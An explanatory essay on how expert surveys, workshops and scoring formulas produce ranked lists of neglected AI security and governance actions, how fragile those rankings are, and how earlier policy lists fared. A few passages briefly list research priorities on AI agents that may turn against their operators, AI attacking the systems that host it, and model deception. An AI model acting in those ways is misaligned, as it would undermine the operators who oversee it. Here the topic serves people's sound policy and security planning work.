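# Ranking neglected actions in AI security and governance when timelines are uncertain

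## What a list of neglected actions is for

In AI security and AI governance, a hit list is a short list of specific, neglected actions that its compilers want someone to take next. Researchers, funders and policy groups publish such lists because proposals for making advanced AI safer far outnumber the people to carry them out. The order matters because a reader with one grant to give or one year to spend will rarely get beyond the first few entries.

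AI security means protecting AI systems, and whatever they can reach, from misuse, theft and unauthorised action. A decade ago the term mostly meant adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that fool image classifiers and of tampering with training data. Its meaning widened once models began to write software and act on other systems on their own. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the whole area where cybersecurity and AI meet. This includes protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), testing whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, using AI for defence, and containing AI agents that may turn against their operators.

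AI governance covers the rules, institutions and company decisions that steer AI. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, by the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2019), defined it as the processes by which people make and implement decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. Dafoe distinguished this descriptive sense from good governance, which he usually judged by whether it was effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive.

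AI security and governance overlap in practice. A channel for AI companies to warn one another of attacks needs secure software, but it also needs legal protection, because competitors who share information may fear antitrust suits. A single list can therefore include both engineering tasks and draft laws, and whoever ranks it has to compare them.

### Goals, priority areas and actions

"Improve security" is a goal. "Incident response" is a priority area, a field of work that contains many possible actions. "Write and test a shared incident playbook by June" is an action. A playbook is a written procedure that sets out which staff do what after an incident, such as a theft of model weights.

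Most published proposals are more specific than an area but less specific than an action. Incident response is one of the 18 priority areas that Gekker and colleagues describe, and they suggest three projects within it: exercises that simulate events such as model theft, software tools for detecting and containing an attack, and standard playbooks for the companies that build models, the organisations that deploy them and regulators. The playbooks would specify when to freeze fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), when to cut off customers' access and when to return to an earlier version of the model. This detail is useful, but none of the projects has an owner, a budget or a date, and two of the three descriptions identify the people who would do the work only as "stakeholders".

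An action needs those blanks filled in. Suppose a nonprofit with two security engineers and a lawyer drafts a playbook for weight theft, two AI companies and a cloud provider rehearse it in a one-day exercise, and the nonprofit publishes a corrected version by 30 June, at a total cost of $300,000. The figures are invented, but they let a funder question whether $300,000 is too much, whether the companies would take part, and whether June leaves enough time. Describing an action in this detail also forces choices that a broader label hides. For example, anyone who proposes a new government office must decide which department would house it, and may find that the most obvious one doesn't want it.

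A priority area is harder to assess in the same way. Incident response could use fifty thousand dollars or fifty million, and the work never ends. An area also has no single value per dollar, because its projects differ. Suppose area A contains three projects that would do 12, 2 and 1 units of good, area B contains three that would do 6 each, and all six cost the same. The average is 5 in A and 6 in B, so a ranking of areas puts B first, even though the best project is in A. A funder who could afford only one project and relied on that ranking would get 6 units of good instead of 12.

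Experts can still usefully rate whole areas if the question specifies a budget and a deadline. In *Expert Survey* (2025), a ranking of research areas in AI reliability and security, respondents rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Tractability is how much of a problem a given increase in resources would solve, so respondents might rate the same areas quite differently given $1 billion over ten years. Each rating applies to an area combined with a budget and a deadline, and those three things are already a good part of what defines an action.

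There are arguments against being this specific. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe predicted that almost any blueprint for the international control of AI drawn up many years in advance would fail. He pointed to the attempts at international control of nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946, which depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the temperaments of a few individuals, none of which an earlier plan could have allowed for. He also estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the finished research: expertise, credibility, connections and trained people who are ready when a decision comes up. A list of dated deliverables could easily miss all of these benefits.

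The objection is strongest for large diplomatic problems that nobody can yet define, and much weaker for a playbook due in June. Dafoe himself qualifies it, suggesting that most people may still do best to concentrate on good research products, since the wider benefits arise as by-products. Someone compiling a list can also include capacity-building as an action, such as "train twelve analysts and place them in government by the end of next year". The cost of that action is easy to state, but its benefit is much harder to estimate, so a ranking that favours actions with easily estimated benefits will tend to place such entries lower.

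### Catalogues, checklists and hit lists

A catalogue describes options without ranking them. It might group governance practices by the stage of an AI system's life at which they apply, then list each group alphabetically. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the legal research institute LawAI, is a larger catalogue. It covers research on the problem, the actors who shape advanced AI, and the options open to them. Newcomers need such catalogues, which can fail them by omitting an option or describing it badly.

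A hit list contains a stronger claim, that some options come first and, by implication, that the rest should wait. Even if it describes every entry correctly, the list can still be wrong because its estimates of the benefits are wrong or because another group has already started the work.

Official checklists look similar to a list of neglected actions but serve a different purpose. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends a set of top AI security actions to organisations of all sizes, as a supplement to its existing advice on IT security. The risks covered include data theft, attacks on AI systems and misuse of AI by an organisation's own users. Every organisation should follow such advice, and a hospital benefits from doing so whether or not other organisations have. An action on a list of neglected actions usually needs doing only once or a few times. For example, after one group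 has written a good shared playbook, a second group adds little by writing another.

Economists call the good done by the next unit of money or labour its marginal value. If a first playbook team prevents 100 units of harm and a second prevents 20, the average is 60, but a third team may prevent only 5. Neglect matters to a ranking because it suggests that the next unit of effort may still do a lot of good, although an action can also be neglected because it is a poor idea.

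*Feedback wanted* lists one person's 130 ideas for contributing to AI safety, compiled while choosing new goals. The top 12 had similar overall scores. The post asked readers in particular which ideas other people were already working on, to avoid duplication. This was a sensible question because small errors can reverse the order when scores are nearly level, and learning that a competent team has already started on an idea is then more useful to the planner than another round of scoring.

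### Who uses the lists

Gekker and colleagues wrote for funders, practitioners, researchers looking for open problems and policymakers looking for gaps in institutions. These readers need different things from a ranking. A funder supports many actions at once, and so cares about entries well below the top and about whether two of them would accomplish the same thing. In the Future of Humanity Institute essay, Dafoe favoured a broad portfolio, arguing that nobody knows which dynamics will prove critical. He added that breadth makes prioritising harder, because a funder who gives some weight to many areas has more comparisons to make than one who dismisses most of them at the start.

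An order that suits one reader of the list may be useless to another. The founder of an organisation commits several years to perhaps a single entry. An official can use only the entries that lie within their office's powers. One of Gekker and colleagues' priority areas is a strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. Independent researchers could draft principles for proportionate responses, but only senior officials can drive the process across government departments. Staff at AI companies can freeze a training run or withdraw a model, which no outside group can do for them.

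People choosing a career also have to consider their own abilities. In *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)*, Miles Brundage named five topics he wanted others to take up after he left OpenAI. He thought all five were extremely important but chose not to work on them because his skills suited other problems better. He invited readers to consider whether one of the topics was the right fit for them.

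### Why the order depends on a date

Much of the work on these lists has to take effect before transformative AI (AI capable enough to change civilisation) arrives. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers several possible markers: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims conflicted with ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He sets the threshold this high because it is the one that matters for planning, since work that matures afterwards is likely to face severe disruption. Lower thresholds have also become less useful, and Ord considers it debatable whether current systems already count as artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI.

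A timeline is the time until transformative AI arrives. It is best stated as a probability distribution over years, because a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Forecasters disagree by decades and revise their views quickly. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding, a milestone on the way to transformative AI, from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months.

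Expected value is the standard tool for choosing under this kind of uncertainty. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the Forethought essay, Ord considers a book that would need about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within those five years at 1 in 5. If the book does 100 units of good when it is in time and none when it is late, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. The risk of being late lowers the book's expected value by a fifth, and the book may well still be worth more than the alternatives.

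The order can change with the forecast. Suppose the incident playbook costs the same as a programme that trains new researchers. The playbook does 10 units of good whenever transformative AI arrives. The training programme does 40 units if AI arrives in fifteen years, but none if AI arrives in two, because the trainees will not be ready. If the two dates are equally likely, training has an expected value of 20 and should come first. The playbook should come first if the early date is 80% likely, since training is then worth only 8. The order switches when the early date is 75% likely. Two people can therefore rank the actions differently even if they agree on every fact about them and make no arithmetic errors.

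Even this example overstates the playbook's value, because the playbook would probably not stay useful for fifteen years. Ord observes that if transformative AI comes in 2028, the American president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be much the same as now. By 2035 all of them may have changed, along with public opinion on regulation, and there may be no one left to follow a procedure built around the companies of 2026.

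Settling on whichever credible date is most convenient is a mistake. Forethought's essay compares people who do this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't, because experts also find a quiet year credible. Waiting for the forecasts to converge is no better. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will remain and it will be too late to start a book or a training programme that needs five years.

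## How lists are made from surveys, interviews and workshops

To turn expert opinion into a list of priorities, someone has to gather candidates, merge duplicates, choose raters, define what a rating means, combine the ratings into scores and cut the list to a readable length. Most readers see only the final list, but the earlier steps matter at least as much, because a badly worded question or a missing group of raters can put a good candidate at a disadvantage before anyone rates it.

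### Gathering the candidates

Gekker and colleagues, whose agenda for AI security appeared in July 2026, first invited 30 senior people from government, industry and nonprofits to be interviewed, and five took part. Researchers used the interview notes to draw up a preliminary list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then proposed more at a workshop. After the researchers removed duplicates, the final pool had 68 candidates.

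For its *Expert Survey* of May 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted published research into 105 areas, grouped these into 20 categories, and revised the list after talking to about 15 experts. The list included only technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings, so laws, treaties and new institutions could not appear in the ranking. Survey respondents suggested 16 research directions that the list had missed.

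Open-ended questions can bring in ideas that nobody has published. For MxSchons' *The 2025 Peregrine Report* (2025), interviewers asked 48 experts at AI companies, government institutes and research groups for the best interventions they could think of, and collected 208 proposals. The drawback is that an idea from one interview has not been compared with those from the other 47. Senior participants at a later retreat made some of these comparisons when they criticised and prioritised the proposals.

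Some compilers start from an earlier edition. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a scientific meeting in May 2026 and updated the 2025 list to reflect, among other things, the spread of autonomous AI agents and the growth of misuse. Updating an existing list saves effort and shows readers what has changed, but an idea left out of the first edition will get into the second only if someone new argues for it.

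The ranking also depends on how finely the compilers divide a topic. *Expert Survey* had separate entries for testing whether a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, whether it can carry out cyberattacks and whether it deceives people. All three finished in the top five. If the researchers had combined them under "evaluations of dangerous capabilities", the topic would have taken one place and two other areas would have entered the top five.

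### Choosing the raters

The institute's researchers invited 515 people, most of whom had written publications used to define the areas. Only 53 of them, about one in ten, rated at least one area. Respondents chose the categories they knew and skipped the rest, so the 546 assessments averaged only 5.2 per area.

The researchers dropped 29 areas because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, such as auditing mechanisms and methods for preventing AI from concentrating power. Few respondents chose to rate these areas, probably because most worked in machine learning or computer science. A reader who sees only the final ranking can't tell an area that experts rejected from one that too few of them rated.

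A larger panel reduces this problem. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. This removes disagreements that come from misreading a definition and keeps participants from deferring to the most senior person. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

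Even with that many raters, the top scores were very close. On a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), the five risks rated most severe averaged between 3.44 and 3.49, and the first three were tied. Power centralisation, which had dropped out of the institute's ranking for lack of ratings, came fourth.

In the Delphi study, too, the experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. Saeri and colleagues then asked the whole panel to pick the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth on that question but twentieth on severity. The two questions differed in wording as well as in who answered them, so the gap can't be attributed to expertise alone. Still, the gap is a reason to check who did the rating before relying on an item's position in a list.

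Specialists know best whether a project could succeed, but it may also pay their salaries. Gekker and colleagues had workshop participants rate importance and seven other experts rate effort. This makes enthusiasm for a project less likely to lower the estimate of its difficulty. However, seven people is a small group to score the effort required for 68 candidates.

### What the question settles in advance

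Respondents to *Expert Survey* rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements about an area. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of additional investment over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

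The second statement puts large and slow projects at a disadvantage. Respondents gave access control and interface hardening, which limits who and what can reach a model, an average of 4.75 for importance, higher than all but a few areas, but only 2.75 for tractability. The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise score" of 13.06, well below the 17 received by the last area in the published top 15. If the question had offered $100 million over five years and respondents had rated tractability at 4.25, the score would have been 20.19, level with the area in third place, even though the merits of access control would have been the same.

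The institute's researchers recognised this effect, so they listed such areas separately and recommended larger programmes lasting two to five years for AI-specific cybersecurity and infrastructure. That was a sensible remedy, though people who pass on a ranking tend to copy only the top few lines.

For the Peregrine interviews, MxSchons asked people to imagine unlimited money and talent, and to name the interventions that would have a substantial impact within two years. Interviewees could then suggest expensive ideas that a question with a $10 million budget would discourage, and they had no reason to prefer a cheap project to a costly one. The deadline still excluded slow projects such as Toby Ord's five-year book, which would have had almost no impact within two years, whatever its budget.

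| Source | What people rated or proposed | Money assumed | Period assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Expert Survey* | 105 technical research areas | About $10 million more per area | Two years |
| MxSchons | Interventions of any kind | Unlimited | Two years |
| Saeri and colleagues | 24 risks | None specified | Five years |
| Gekker and colleagues | 68 AI security projects | None specified; raters judged effort | No deadline in the definition of importance |

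Raters' expectations about when transformative AI will arrive can affect their ratings even when the question gives no date. Gekker and colleagues, for example, defined importance as how significant an area is for advancing AI security, given current threats. A rater who expects transformative AI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2045 could agree about how well a hardware project would work but rate it differently, because only the second expects it to be finished in time. The average rating then combines judgments based on two different, unrecorded forecasts.

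Ratings for a fixed period also go out of date. The institute collected its answers between December 2024 and March 2025, so the two years they cover end by March 2027. Anyone making a grant after that would be relying on tractability ratings for a period that is already over.

The threshold for harm also affects which work a list favours. After testing a draft of their questionnaire, Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage every year. The institute had used the $10 billion figure for severe harm, which lets ordinary, continuing losses such as fraud count towards an area's importance. A much higher threshold would favour work on rare disasters.

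The Delphi study has a more basic limitation for anyone compiling a list of actions, which is that it ranks risks. A funder may achieve less by working on a risk with a 20% chance of catastrophe and no known remedy than on one with an 8% chance that a cheap measure would halve. Saeri and colleagues state that they did not ask which measures would work or how tractable each risk was. They did ask experts to rate the risks again, assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address them. The estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities then fell by about ten percentage points, to 12%. The size of such a fall is an uncertain measure of tractability, because each expert may have imagined different policies and high estimates have more room to fall.

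A summary for a wider audience can easily lose this distinction. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the web page that presents the study, says the experts concluded that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement. The experts had rated who was responsible for each risk, and some of their comments called for regulation, but nobody had asked them to compare regulation with other remedies.

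### Combining the ratings

*Expert Survey* multiplies importance by tractability, which penalises an area that does badly on either. The highest possible score is 5 × 5 = 25. Many funders use a longer version of this formula that also includes neglectedness.

First place went to research on forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow. Three people rated its importance, and all three gave it a 5. Four people rated its tractability, with an average of 4.25, so its promise score was 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. Suppose that one of the three had answered 4 for importance:

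- The average importance would be (5 + 5 + 4) ÷ 3 = 4.67.
- The promise score would be 4.67 × 4.25 = 19.83.
- The area would drop to third, behind evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (20.22) and evaluations of deception and related behaviour (20.19).

Which of the 105 research areas ranks first depends on whether one person answered "agree" or "strongly agree". The fourth-place area, oversight of AI agents, is less sensitive to a single answer. Nine people rated it, and if one of them had rated its importance a point lower, its score of 19.70 would have fallen by about 0.47, compared with 1.42 for the leader. The sixth-place area, detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, had 16 raters and would have lost only 0.27. A cautious reader might reasonably trust those two entries more than the top three.

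Gekker and colleagues used a more elaborate calculation:

**cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))**

Effort includes money, organisational complexity, coordination and practical difficulty. Two researchers counted the existing projects by searching for work of a suitable scale aimed at the same goal. The formula adds 1 to this count for the new project that a reader might start, and divides the value equally among all the projects. If an area has no existing projects, its score is its importance divided by its effort. If the researchers had missed one project there, the correct score would be half as large.

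Before averaging the importance ratings, they converted the five points of the scale to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, numbers based on the verbal descriptions that raters had received. The conversion makes sense if the best projects are many times as valuable as the merely good ones, because an ordinary scale from 1 to 5 would understate the difference. The negative value lets raters mark down a project that might do harm.

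The drawback is that the top rating dominates the score, because one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. If ten people all rate a project 4, its importance is 10. If three of them change their rating to 5, it rises to 37. In a panel of 14, with some ratings missing, the result can depend on one person's 5.

The top project on each list depends on one person's rating in this way. The appendix gives the average and spread of each project's ratings, which is enough to work out the individual answers. The national strategy for deterring foreign states came first on importance, with a score of 46.89. Its average and spread fit nine raters giving it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. If one of the 5s had been a 4, the score would have been 36.89 and the strategy would have come sixth.

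The most cost-effective entry is even more fragile. It is an open resource hub of trusted security tools, guidance and training material. Its importance score of 8.75 is consistent with twelve raters giving it one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and a 1. Those ratings average 2.75 on the original scale, slightly below the midpoint. The single 5 contributed 100 of the 105 total points. If that person had answered 4, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness would have fallen from 2.29 to about 0.33, lower than anything else on the published list.

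The hub may still be a good idea. It scored well because it is easy to build and few others are building it, and an easy project can be worth doing even if it is not very important. But the case for putting it first depends on one person's opinion that it belonged in the highest category, and eleven others disagreed.

### Cutting the list

Gekker and colleagues published a top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness. The scores on the two lists are in different units.

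| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National AI deterrence strategy (46.89) | AI security resource hub (2.29) |
| 2 | Information and incident sharing (46.75) | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (1.27) |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents (46.00) | Incident response frameworks and playbooks (1.00) |
| 4 | Confidential computing (42.73) | Risk management framework for AI agents (0.84) |
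| 5 | Research on generating secure code (41.00) | Threat models of AI attacking the systems that host it (0.65) |
| 6 | Public-private security partnerships (38.50) | Information and incident sharing (0.59) |
| 7 | Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems (36.83) | AI security standards (0.54) |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights (35.54) | Analysis of how AI capabilities could affect society (0.53) |
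| 9 | Formal verification of security properties (35.20) | Standard taxonomy of terms (0.51) |
| 10 | Risk management framework for AI agents (33.14) | Enhanced background checks for sensitive staff (0.48) |

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data and model weights while a computer processes them. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system cannot do certain things.

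Most of the cost-effective entries are documents, standards or shared tools that a small team could produce. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), an announcement by Irregular, which co-led the project, calls these entries foundational. It says the most important entries tend to need either large institutions or deep technical research, and that many are also among the hardest to carry out. This matches the scores, in which deterrence was about five times as important as the resource hub, but its effort multiplied by the number of competing projects was nearly 70 times as large.

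Two areas appear on both lists: information and incident sharing, and a risk management framework for AI agents. Much of this overlap comes from editing after the ratings were collected, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that these areas are safe choices for a funder who cares about both measures.

Information and incident sharing combines three of the original candidates. The first was for governments to share intelligence about threats with AI companies, which scored 46.75 for importance but only 0.14 for cost-effectiveness. The second was to recommend protocols for reporting security incidents, which scored 32.50 and 0.59. The third was an organisation for companies and government to exchange information, which scored 37.89 and 0.08. The merged entry is high on the importance list because of the first candidate and is on the cost-effectiveness list because of the second. None of the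 three was in the top ten on both measures.

The framework for AI agents had ranked eleventh for importance and moved into the top ten when the merger freed a place. Auditing protocols were the only candidate to reach both top tens on their original scores, and their cost-effectiveness score of 1.74 was second only to the resource hub's. Gekker and colleagues kept them on the importance list but left them off the cost-effectiveness list, and they disclose this in a note to the full table. A funder choosing one project from the cost-effectiveness list alone will not learn that auditing protocols came second.

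Simpler mistakes can also happen when a list is cut. The institute's researchers wrote that every area in their top 15 averaged at least 4 for both importance and tractability. Two of the 15 averaged only 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability, so applying the rule strictly would have left 13.

Some proposals keep coming up under different methods. Late in 2024, 76 experts rated 27 measures from published literature for reducing large-scale risks from AI. Three stood out: incident reporting combined with security information sharing, external audits before a model's release, and pre-release risk assessments. More than 60% of the experts endorsed them in each of four risk areas, and more than 40% included them in their preferred combination of measures. Incident sharing and auditing also did well in the 2026 workshop. Results for some of the hard projects were similar in *Expert Survey* and in Gekker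 and colleagues' ranking. *Expert Survey* rated confidential computing as highly important (4.57) but relatively intractable (3.43), and Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth on importance, with a cost-effectiveness of only 0.02.

This kind of agreement deserves more weight than the exact order of either list. It would deserve even more if the panels were independent, but experts in a small field read the same reports and go to the same meetings, and people compiling a new list usually draw their candidates from the old ones.

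### Raters and compilers with something to sell

Three of the people who wrote the 2026 agenda work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, evaluations and security audits to AI companies and governments. Two of them, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-founded the company and own shares in it. In their disclosure statement, Gekker and colleagues name four recommendations that could enlarge Irregular's market: specifications for red-teaming, auditing protocols, public-private partnerships and security standards. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop.

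Another co-author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes software for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure lists three recommendations that match the company's products: the risk management framework, the permission frameworks and formal verification. Seven of the 18 priority areas fit the business of one of the two companies.

RAND, the research organisation that co-led the work, put the paper through its own review to manage these conflicts. The reviewers had no financial interest in the affected organisations and received the full disclosure before they began. RAND asked them whether anything in the interviews, the workshop or the scoring could systematically favour the conflicted parties, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

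That is more protection than most lists have. It works best against a slanted formula or an overstated conclusion, which a reviewer can find in the text, and less well against choices a reviewer can't detect, such as whom the organisers thought to invite or how they worded a candidate. The disclosure covers the people who wrote the paper but not those who rated the projects. Half of the 14 workshop participants came from industry, and their names are confidential, so an outsider can't recalculate the scores to exclude anyone who stood to gain.

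The overlap between recommendations and products could also have an innocent explanation. People who think red-teaming is important start red-teaming companies, and they learn from the work what the field lacks. The choice of what to publish is not clear evidence of self-interest either. Leaving auditing off the cost-effectiveness list hid a strong result for one of Irregular's services, but it also moved red-teaming, another of its services, up to second place.

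People who contribute to a list can have a non-commercial interest in what it recommends. Many of the people interviewed for the Peregrine Report worked at organisations that could carry out the projects they proposed, and MxSchons later shared the report with the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving and other funders. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank did not influence the data, analysis or reporting, and the core researchers declared no competing interests.

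Academics also have a stake in the results because they need grants. Of the 31 respondents to *Expert Survey* who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. They may well have been right, but the survey was anonymous, and the researchers could not check whether people had rated their own fields more generously than others. The researchers suggest that future rounds ask respondents for their area of expertise and include it in the analysis. Anyone could then recalculate each area's score without the ratings of people who work in it and see whether the ranking changes.

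## What became of earlier lists

Some published lists are now old enough for readers to compare them with events, although most leave out information that a fair comparison needs.

### Twelve ideas for American policy

Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, listed in no particular order twelve policies that he thought would reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, and sat on Anthropic's board without shares or pay. He wrote that none of the ideas was original to him and that, to his knowledge, none was detailed enough to implement immediately.

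By early December 2026, none of the twelve was clearly in force across the United States in the form he described.

| Idea | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Export controls on frontier models | Adopted, then withdrawn | A January 2025 rule covered some model weights |
| 2. Security features on advanced chips | Partly adopted | Nvidia requires location software for some customers, and a bill is close to passing |
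| 3. Chip tracking and licences for large clusters | Partly adopted | Licences cover some overseas data centres |
| 4. Licences to develop frontier models | Not adopted | No federal licence exists |
| 5. Security requirements for developers | Not adopted | No general federal requirement exists |
| 6. Required testing, some of it by outside auditors | Proposed | A House draft would set minimum safety standards |
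| 7. Funding for specific kinds of safety research | Unclear | The list gives no amount |
| 8. Funding for defensive security research | Unclear | The list gives no amount |
| 9. A narrow antitrust exemption for safety work | Not adopted | No such exemption exists in federal law |
| 10. Incident reporting | Partly adopted | California requires it |
| 11. Clearer liability for harm | Unclear | A court ruling or a state law might count |
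| 12. Means of shutting down large clusters quickly | Not adopted | No federal rule requires a cutoff switch |

How well the list did depends on the date of grading. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large computing clusters, which was part of the third idea. In January 2025 his administration also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. President Trump revoked the order later that month, and his administration dropped the export rule in May. A grader in mid-January 2025 would have counted two partial successes that were gone by June.

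The third idea has since made some progress through export controls. Muehlhauser wanted to require a licence for any large concentration of advanced chips, so that the government could see where someone might train a dangerous model. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a Commerce Department rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. This rule does much less than Muehlhauser proposed, because the licence requirement depends on who the customer is.

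Several entries are hard to grade because of their wording. Muehlhauser thought even the broadest funding for defensive security research would help, so a small grant might satisfy the eighth idea. He was much more particular about the seventh and warned that badly specified safety funding could widen the gap between what AI can do and what researchers can control, so even a large federal programme might count as a failure. It is unclear whether a state law can satisfy the tenth. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the list was about the United States as a whole.

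### Security levels for model weights

Muehlhauser's fifth idea was "extra-stringent" security for frontier models, but he didn't define stringent. A year later, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues supplied a definition in a report for RAND. They identified 38 ways to steal model weights and, according to Irregular's summary, estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. They then defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the last, so a regulator who wants stringent security can now specify a level.

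Others have since used RAND's scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, turns the top level into requirements for data centres. It defines that level as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities.

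A recommended level is only a target. To check a company's claim that it had reached the fourth level, outsiders would need access to its staff, buildings and networks, and the evidence they wanted would be useful to thieves. The report has clearly changed how people discuss security, but that doesn't establish how much harder the weights are to steal.

A company could meet the 2024 recommendations for protecting weights in full and still lose much of its advantage if other secrets were stolen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the methods and design knowledge behind AI systems, and finds 44 ways to steal them. A thief can obtain some of these secrets from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

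### Locating chips

Location verification means checking where a chip is without relying on its owner's word. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but officials have had no reliable way to learn where a chip ends up after it is sold. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from IAPS, the think tank behind the *Expert Survey*, compared several methods. Satellite positioning is precise, but equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal. The paper favoured measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

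A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a cryptographic proof of its identity. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the response arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Shanghai is roughly 3,750 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 37 milliseconds to respond to a server in Malaysia. A smuggler can delay the response, but that only makes the chip seem further away.

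Ordinary internet traffic is slower than this limit, and an estimate based on typical speeds can be wrong. A well-equipped smuggler could use a private fibre line to make a distant chip seem closer. IAPS still judged the method good enough for export enforcement, and estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Policymakers soon took up the idea. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification for exported chips within 180 days of becoming law, as TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported. In July the US AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification. By December Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification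 tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

Industry continued to oppose a legal requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account. If Foster is right, an expert who relied on the association's statement would have underestimated the idea's tractability.

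On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the software, which already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Three days later, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

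This is about as good a record as a policy paper could hope for, but the bill's effect on smuggling may be small. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the bill also accepts site inspections or sworn statements from companies, so an exporter could comply without timing any signals. The bill also gives officials no way to switch off a chip they find in the wrong country. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out, in defence of the bill, that its text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. Muehlhauser had suggested remote shutdown as one use for security features on chips.

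Nvidia's software has a more immediate weakness. It doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled stock on its own, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped a customer in Malaysia the servers that were reportedly found in Shanghai with advanced Nvidia chips. Counting the chips that run the software is a poor way to measure smuggling if the smuggled chips don't run it.

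### Projects in search of founders

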